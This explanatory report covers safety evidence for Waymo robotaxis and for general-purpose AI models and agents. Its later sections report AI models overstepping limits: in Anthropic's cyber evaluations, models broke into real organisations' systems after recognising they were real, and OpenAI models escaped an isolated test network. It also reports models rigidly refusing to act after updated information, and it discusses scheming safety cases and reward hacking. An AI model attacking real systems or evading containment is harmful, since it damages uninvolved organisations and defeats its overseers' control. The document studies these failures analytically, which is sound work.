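The Waymo crash counts come from reports that federal rules require, and they include crashes regardless of who was at fault. An injury to a cyclist or someone in another car counts the same as an injury to a passenger. For human drivers, Waymo's researchers combine police records with estimates of miles driven in the same areas. They include only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo uses, exclude freeways, and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo's staff have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, most recently for 56.7 million miles, and anyone can download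 the data and repeat the calculation.

Waymo's researchers count crashed vehicles, rather than crashes, for both Waymo and human drivers. Police reports show an average of 1.8 vehicles per crash. When two human drivers collide, two vehicles in the human population have crashed, but when a Waymo car collides with a human driver, only one Waymo vehicle has. A critic could easily compare Waymo's crashed vehicles with the number of human crashes by mistake, which would make Waymo look nearly twice as bad as it is.

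Chance is not a plausible explanation for Waymo's lower rates of injury crashes or of serious injuries and deaths. Waymo's rates imply about 182 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,023. A 95 percent Poisson interval around 182 runs from about 157 to 210, which puts the reduction between 79 and 85 percent if the human figure is right. For serious injuries and deaths, the count is only about three, against an expected 58. The interval around three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could be anywhere from 85 to 99 percent.

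An error in the human crash rate would affect the comparison more than chance would. Many people do not report minor injury crashes to the police, so Waymo's researchers adjust the human rate upward, assuming that 32 percent go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage from 82 to 74 percent. The correction is a national estimate, and nobody knows how well it fits these cities. But the difference is large even without it, and the figures for airbag deployments and serious injuries do not use it.

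Waymo's count is also uncertain, though less so. A crash counts as serious only if a police report confirms it, and the company marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. Because the count is only three, two or three missing reports would noticeably change the percentage, but the rate would still be much lower than the human one.

Waymo has an interest in the outcome, so independent work is valuable. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published its own comparison, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers tried to count only crashes that an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, so they read the reports and judged whether each crash qualified. Of 736 crashes on public roads involving automated cars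 from several companies, they kept about 22 percent.

Waymo's cars were in 68 percent fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and in 81 percent fewer injury crashes, which is remarkably close to Waymo's own figure. The results for individual cities varied a good deal:

- Phoenix: 76 percent fewer
- Los Angeles: 71 percent fewer
- San Francisco: 35 percent fewer
- Austin: 4 percent more

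The comparison depends on 64 driverless crashes in total, and Austin contributed too few miles for its figure to mean much. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, so its cars there seem to have had a fair number of crashes that were serious enough to report but injured nobody.

IIHS was much less satisfied with the federal data than with the cars. Companies are required to report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so the researchers could not calculate a crash rate for any other company. David Harkey, the institute's president, said the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

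Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found another problem in the same data. The study is a preprint by one researcher, who used a language model to classify the crash reports, so its results deserve some caution. About 52 percent of the driverless crashes in the study involved a car with no passenger, so nobody inside could be hurt. Someone was injured in 28 percent of the automated cars' crashes, compared with 66 percent of the crashes of human-driven cars. When the automated cars carried passengers, someone was injured in 44 percent of crashes. Empty cars therefore account for about 42 percent of the apparent difference in severity.

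Waymo answers this objection by pointing out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injuries. This is a good argument that the cars do avoid serious collisions. Empty cars also reduce harm because there are fewer people in them to get hurt, but this part of the benefit comes from how the company runs its fleet and would shrink if Waymo kept its cars full.

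Another weakness is that the operators write the crash reports themselves. Jang used a language model to classify, from the written descriptions, which vehicle had hit the other. In 26 crashes the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model's classification matched in only seven. The descriptions also often left out that police had attended. The operators need not have lied, but a regulator who relies on their descriptions will get a more favourable picture of the automated cars than one who looks at the damage.

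Even so, Jang found a pattern that favours automated cars. In fairly serious rear-end crashes, the automated car is usually the one in front. It struck another vehicle about 0.12 times for every time it was struck, while the ratio for human drivers is 1 by definition. Abrupt braking by the automated car could produce this pattern, but Jang looked for signs of it and did not find them in the rear-end crashes. The pattern is consistent with Waymo's own figures, in which rear-end crashes make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes and have fallen by only 48 percent, compared with 96 percent for collisions between vehicles at intersections.

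Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The reductions were 86 and 90 percent when compared with people who drove recent car models, so newer cars with better safety equipment explain little of the gap.

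This is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than the average driver on the same city streets, because several methods with different weaknesses support the same conclusion. The evidence does not yet cover deaths, as Waymo acknowledges. It also cannot settle whether the risk is acceptable, a question for which the company refers readers to its safety case.

### The school buses

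A crash record can also miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet led to anyone being hit. Texas, like other states, requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be about to cross the road. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for such buses and then driving on too early.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The company had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This caused no known trouble until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software could then treat the waiting car as blocking the school bus, and the car moved off to clear the way. Keeping out of the way of buses and improving predictions are both sensible aims, but combining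 them created the danger, much as on Mars Polar Lander.

The fleet's earlier miles could not have revealed this behaviour, because the earlier software did not produce it. It was found through monitoring on the road. Waymo identified the first known case on 22 September, about a week after sending the release to most of the fleet. Its engineers traced the cause in October, and the company installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. Waymo reported that the behaviour had led to 12 citations and no collisions.

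This was a quick response for the car industry, where owners may drive for months before a dealer replaces a part, but it also meant that the test took place among schoolchildren. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025) reported that the Austin school district had counted 19 incidents since the start of the school year. In one, a student was still crossing the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets while the buses were running. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told KSAT that the updates had improved the cars' performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers".

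On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006), covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. In its filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and says "a majority" came after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

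Most incidents came after the fix, but we can infer little from that without knowing how many school buses the cars met before and after it. The faulty release was on the road for about two months before Waymo had replaced it everywhere, and roughly eight months of school followed before the query. Suppose the cars also met twice as many school buses per month in the later period because the service had grown. They would then have had eight times as many encounters after the fix as before it. Even if the fix had prevented 80 percent of violations, there would still be 16 incidents after it for every 10 before.

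We would also expect the same majority if the fix had done very little. Only the number of encounters can distinguish between the two explanations. The crash record does not help because the violations did not end in crashes.

Waymo's reply has a similar gap, because a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or police officer catches it and someone decides to issue one. The first case Waymo identified did not lead to a citation. Months without citations are encouraging, but violations could still have gone unpunished in that time.

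The software update could hardly have removed the cause of one incident that followed it. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reports that on the morning of 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus. The car had stopped correctly and sent the right question, but the car and the company together still broke the law.

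Five other vehicles passed the same bus during the same stop, so Peña's claim that the cars do better than people around school buses may be true. Doing better than those drivers would have been easy, and it is a weak standard when the person at risk is a child who has been told that traffic will stop.

A better measure would be the number of violations per 1,000 encounters with a stopped school bus, counted separately for each software version and including the remote assistants' mistakes. Regulators could then see whether the November fix had worked and whether a later release had undone it. So far the public does not have even the numerator, because NHTSA withheld the total number of incidents from the published filing.

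## Does the distinction hold for general-purpose AI models and agents?

A robotaxi does one job, on streets its operator can list. The developer of a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it, has to test the model before release without knowing who will use it or where. People use the same model to write wedding speeches, check tax returns and repair software. They also run it as an agent that can take actions itself, such as sending messages, changing files or spending money. Researchers disagree about whether testing before release can show that a model is safe.

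### An email can be harmless or harmful

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that general-purpose AI models mostly cannot be made safe in themselves. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a file, as many honest office emails do. The harm is in the file, which the model never sees. A developer could therefore stop the model from writing phishing emails only by making it refuse to write emails at all.

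Suppose one in 10,000 requests for such an email comes from a criminal and the requests all look alike. A model that refuses them all turns away 9,999 honest people for each criminal, and the criminal can still write the email without help.

The same problem arises with propaganda, because even if a model never produced a false statement, a propagandist could present its summaries of true news stories in a misleading way. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences where the harm would occur, for example in email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. A company that runs a model can also review an account afterwards, because hundreds of requests together may show a pattern that isn't visible in any single request.

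They limit this claim mainly to deliberate misuse and say that it applies less strongly to accidents. They also accept a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They first listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the subject consented. They now count these images as an example of their argument, but still think it worthwhile for a model to refuse all nudes. So even on their account, whether to build a refusal into a model depends partly on how much harmless use the refusal would block.

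Context can matter just as much when the user is honest. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers from three leading models to questions about health and money, and had another language model rate the answers' safety from 1 to 7. It rated them about 5, or "safe", when it had no information about the user. It rated the same answers about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", when it also had the profile of a highly vulnerable user, who might be in debt, chronically ill and isolated. Including in the questions the details that people said they would disclose did not close the gap. The study was exploratory, and the researchers did not check the ratings against human experts on a large scale, so the two-point drop is only a rough figure.

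Developers can try to supply the missing context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes sorting a model's outputs into risk categories, such as advanced virology, and releasing them only to users with matching verified credentials. This could help a virologist whose legitimate question looks alarming. It would do little to prevent phishing, because people don't need credentials to send email.

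### Does an agent need restraint of its own?

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied in May 2024 with the essay *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model, and sometimes in the system around it or the place where people use it. He objects to blanket statements that rule out either.

The two essays disagree less than their titles suggest, because they use "model property" differently. Narayanan and Kapoor mean that the model alone does not determine whether harm results, while O'Keefe means that changing the model can reduce harm. Both can be true, just as better brakes make a car safer even though its safety also depends on the road. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that training models to refuse harmful requests is not useless.

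The case for changing the model is stronger for agents. A phishing email does no harm until a criminal sends it, a scanner misses it and somebody opens the attachment. An agent that deletes a database or transfers money may act within seconds, with no person or filter to stop it.

An agent's surroundings are also much harder to describe than a robotaxi's. An agent with a web browser can reach millions of sites, many of which change every day. Nobody can list them in advance or write a rule for each, so its developer cannot state every assumption about the environment that a proof of safety would depend on. The agent therefore needs some general restraint that applies in places its developer never considered, such as leaving other people's systems alone unless it has permission to use them.

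O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, argue that before a government entrusts agents with its powers, it should verify that they will obey the law even when someone instructs them not to. *Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article by O'Keefe and colleagues, makes the broader case for designing agents this way. The law is a practical source of restraint because it comes from a fairly small set of authoritative texts, and courts can settle disputes about what it means. It also covers situations that no developer foresaw. For example, the law against theft applies to new websites.

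But even an agent that always tries to obey the law needs the kind of context that Narayanan and Kapoor say models lack. For example, breaking into a company's computer is legal if the company has hired you to test its defences and usually a crime if it has not, though the commands may be identical.

A developer can avoid some of this difficulty by giving the agent less power. An agent without a payment card cannot overspend, even if it makes mistakes. This is the software version of inherently safe design, and it has the same drawback of limiting usefulness, since many people want an agent to buy things or change files for them.

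Some researchers still firmly hold that safety belongs to the whole system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) regards scores on safety benchmarks as properties of a component. It argues that good scores are necessary but do not establish safety on their own, even if nearly everything a product does depends on one large model. The paper compares relying on good scores alone with Boeing's approach to the 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's successful use in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for its use in the new airliner, but the airliner's version differed in important ways and led to fatal accidents.

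Kroll and colleagues also reject questions about risk "from AI" in general, because they draw attention away from particular real-world systems. This goes too far for agents, because anyone analysing an agent's role in a hospital or a bank has to know how it behaves when its instructions do not fit the situation, and much of that behaviour depends on the model.

The remaining dispute is mostly about how much to rely on the model's training. That depends on how well the trained restraint works when circumstances change.

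### When waiting is the harmful choice

Developers often train models to be cautious, for example by not interfering with other people's files or programs. This is usually sensible, but *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, 2026) describes a case where it isn't. A background process is writing a lot of data on a file server. At first it looks like the nightly compression job, so the cautious choice is for the agent to make a note and wait for review. Then a monitor shows that the process is scrambling files, at a rate of more than 4,000 in 90 seconds. If the agent waits now, the process will destroy the data, so the agent should stop it.

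To test whether models adapt to such changes, the researchers used 351 dilemmas from PacifAIst, a multiple-choice safety benchmark. The dilemmas involve conflicts between human safety and the AI's own survival, competition for scarce resources, and chances to pursue a goal by evading oversight. Each model answered every question twice, the second time with a short update that made a different answer the best one. The four available actions stayed the same. The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 commonsense questions to check whether the models were simply bad at using new information.

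The main measure is the share of questions on which a model chose the same action again after the update, counting only those on which it first chose the intended action. If a model first chose the intended action on 80 of 100 questions and chose it again after the update on 20 of those 80, its rate is 25 percent, and a lower rate is better.

| Model | Safety questions | Commonsense questions | Gap in percentage points |
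|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.6% | 21.8% | 55.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.8% | 15.5% | 28.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 11.5% | 24.5 |
| Phi-4 14B | 35.9% | 15.5% | 20.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 35.9% | 16.0% | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.0% | 22.1% | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.8% | 10.7% | 12.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.2% | 8.4% | 8.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.8% | 20.2% | 7.7 |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 19.1% | 11.4% | 7.7 |
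| Grok 4.20 | 18.2% | 11.9% | 6.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.2% | 15.4% | 0.8 |
| **Average** | **32.4%** | **15.1%** | **17.4** |

(Some gaps differ by 0.1 from the figures beside them because of rounding.)

All 12 models kept giving an outdated answer more often on the safety questions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, accounts for a good part of the average gap, which falls to 13.9 points without it. Qwen3 32B had almost no gap, so a model can do well on the original questions without becoming much more likely to repeat outdated answers on safety questions.

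An ordinary safety test would not have revealed the difference. On the questions about scarce resources, every model chose the intended action at least 91 percent of the time before the update. Afterwards, they stuck to it between 13.7 and 90 percent of the time, depending on the model.

Choi and Kwon also examined 121 written explanations that models gave for wrong answers. All the explanations took the update into account, except some from Llama 3.1 8B. The most common pattern was a refusal to take a certain kind of action whatever the situation. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unusual because 14 of its 21 explanations dismissed the update as invented or manipulative.

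That suspicion is sometimes justified. An attacker could get an agent to shut down a harmless process by typing a false report that the process is destroying files. The researchers acknowledge that their measure may count reasonable scepticism as rigidity. They did not test how easily the models would accept false updates, so a model that accepted every update would get a perfect score.

How suspicious a model should be depends on where it runs. An agent should usually act on updates if only a trusted monitor can add them, but check them first if any stranger can. A developer who trains the same level of suspicion into a model for every customer is assuming that this level suits all of their environments.

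Safeguards outside the model can have the same weakness. In a smaller test with 24 scenarios, including the file server, Choi and Kwon tried three filters that checked only the agent's proposed action. The filters caught none of the 24 harmful choices, because a decision to wait looks harmless by itself. A fourth filter, which also received the current state of the system, caught all 24 and blocked none of the correct actions. This was an ideal case, since the filter had all the information the agent had. The test suggests that an external safety check helps only if it has information about the surroundings.

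### Upstream and downstream safety

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), McDermid, Jia and Habli, researchers at the University of York, try to connect safety work on models with safety work on particular uses. They call the developer's work on a general-purpose model "upstream". It includes testing for dangerous abilities, asking experts to attack the model, and training it to refuse harmful requests. "Downstream" safety is the older engineering practice of analysing a system in the setting where people will use it.

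Their example of downstream work is a humanoid robot. In a care home it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit its force. In a factory the people most at risk are probably the maintenance workers, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach. Engineers could not tell from a general test of the robot's abilities which safeguard mattered more.

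The standards of evidence also differ greatly. Safety engineers may aim for no more than one dangerous failure in a million hours, while in some tests of language models, attackers get past the safeguards tens of percent of the time. McDermid and colleagues add that nobody can say whether such a rate is acceptable without knowing how the model will be used. It might be tolerable in a program that suggests recipes but not in one that sets the dose on a hospital pump.

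To connect the two, they want upstream testers to report the general ways a model tends to fail. One is distributional shift, in which a model receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. Another is reward hacking, in which it satisfies the measure of success without doing the task. Downstream engineers would then work out what each failure could mean in their own system. If a driverless car moved from France to Germany, they would ask whether the road signs differ, whether similar signs mean the same thing, and whether the signs are the same size, since size affects how far away the car can detect them.

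Engineers already have a method for such questions, the hazard and operability study, in which they go through a system with prompts such as "omission", "commission", "too much" and "other than". If a shipping company used a language model to plan voyages, its engineers might ask under "omission" what happens if the plan leaves out a new wind farm. Under "other than", they might consider a plan that suits a ship with a shallower hull.

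The results would go into a modular safety case. One module would contain the evidence about the general-purpose model, another would cover the version adapted to plan voyages, and a third would cover the whole ship, including its crew and backup equipment. A fourth would argue that the benefits justify the remaining risks. Other companies using the same model could reuse the evidence about it but would have to write their own arguments about their ships.

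This division of work is sensible, but it could be hard to carry out. One of the researchers advised on an electric motor that a carmaker could fit to each wheel, to the rear axle, or in other combinations. Analysing the motor for all these uses was more complicated than analysing it in one car, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor. McDermid and colleagues call the plan to carry over the old methods speculative, partly because it is hard to define a deviation when a model has no narrow task to deviate from.

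They also warn against using one model to supervise another. If both learned from the same data, they may have the same blind spots.

### A safety case for Gemini

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case addresses *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. DeepMind argues that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and some awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by scheming. The company cites test results as evidence that Gemini lacks at least one of these.

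Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The reviewers found that the published document did not adequately describe the system or the environment it was meant to cover.

It leaves open whether the system is only the language model or also includes tools, long-term memory and safeguards. A model with a few minutes of memory and no tools may fail a test of stealth that it would pass with months of notes and access to the company's code. The reviewers therefore could not tell how well the version Google DeepMind tested represented the one its staff would use.

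The stated environment is "internal deployment", but the document does not explain which teams would use the model, what they would use it for, or who would check its work. "Internal" could mean a small research group, or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. A harmful change to a research notebook might affect a few people, while one to Android could affect a large part of the world.

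Google DeepMind also left "severe harm" undefined, so the reviewers set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. They also found no explanation of how long the safety case would remain valid. The case assumes the model lacks certain abilities, but developers deliberately improve some of them because they also make the model more useful.

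The missing description of the environment weakens the main argument. Google DeepMind assumes that ordinary oversight prevents people from causing severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy. The reviewers point to a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024 and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. The update did this damage without stealth because it went out through a trusted route and the usual checks failed to stop it. Whether a model could do similar damage depends on which routes it can use.

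Their other example is less convincing. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after it installed faulty code, but the loss was less than half their threshold for severe harm.

Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests moderately support the claim that Gemini lacks exceptional stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind designed, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks such stealth in actual use.

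The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind, which may have unpublished descriptions of the system and its oversight. They also judged the document by the standard for deciding whether to deploy a model, although it was unclear whether the company had used the document for that purpose or only as research. They praised the document's clear structure and openness, and attributed its gaps to the state of the field rather than to this company alone.

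### Tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had got into real organisations' computers. OpenAI announced its case on 21 July. Anthropic then searched its own records and found three incidents, which it described on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

Anthropic was measuring how well its Claude models could break into computers, so that it could design safeguards before releasing them. In each exercise, a model had to find a piece of information hidden in a fictional company's network. Anthropic wrote in the instructions that the network was a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. In six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, a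 model entered real systems, which belonged to three organisations in total. Anthropic did not report how many runs had internet access, so the rate among those runs cannot be calculated.

| Model | Runs | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real, and continued each time |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then wrongly decided that it was in a simulation |
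| An internal research model | 1 | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |

A false assumption about the environment can explain the incidents. In Jackson's terms, the testers' W included the statement that everything a model could reach was part of the exercise. If that had been true, the attacks would have harmed nobody, and the models would have been doing what the testers wanted to measure. Anthropic leans towards this explanation, calling the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment (a harness is the software that runs a test). It points out that such exercises often include realistic details, so those details alone don't show that a target is real. It also says that the safeguards on its public models, which it had switched off, would have blocked the attacks.

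The other explanation is that the models should have held back anyway. Mythos 5 correctly concluded in its written reasoning that its plan would be wrong on the real internet. It then took the 2026 date on the systems as a sign that they were staged, and did not reconsider. Fifteen real systems ran the harmful code it released. Anthropic thinks this conduct fell short of what it wants, whatever the model believed, and plans more training to correct it.

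Opus 4.7's behaviour is harder to excuse. According to Anthropic's account of that incident, the model decided in two of the four runs that the real company must be part of the exercise. Elsewhere in the same statement, Anthropic uses this belief to explain every run in which a model recognised a real system and continued, but its more detailed account supports that explanation for only two.

A model does not have to be certain that a target is real before it has good reason to stop. Suppose that abandoning an exercise unnecessarily wastes $100 and that breaking into a real company does $100,000 of damage. If p is the probability that the target is real, stopping is the cheaper choice when:

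100,000·p > 100·(1 − p)

This is true whenever p is above about 0.1 percent. A model that followed this rule strictly would abandon many realistic exercises, so its developer would underestimate what it can do. It would be better to let the model pause and ask the testers, as a Waymo car can ask a remote worker.

Both explanations are right, and they matter for different decisions. A properly sealed network would have prevented all three incidents, however the models behaved, so for future tests Anthropic should fix the network first. But customers want agents that can work on the open internet, which nobody can seal. The decision to trust a model there should depend more on what it does when its instructions conflict with what it finds.

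According to Anthropic's summary, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown weakness and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. If the machine can find a way out, "the test network is isolated" does not belong in Jackson's W, because whether it is true depends on what the machine does. To rely on isolation, a developer also needs evidence about what the model can do and what it will try.

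Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* that Anthropic's models also "broke out". Anthropic maintains that the models used a connection that was already open and never deliberately tried to escape. The company was discussing an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI models.

Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped, though it cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. Before it stopped, that model had scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broken into a real company's application.
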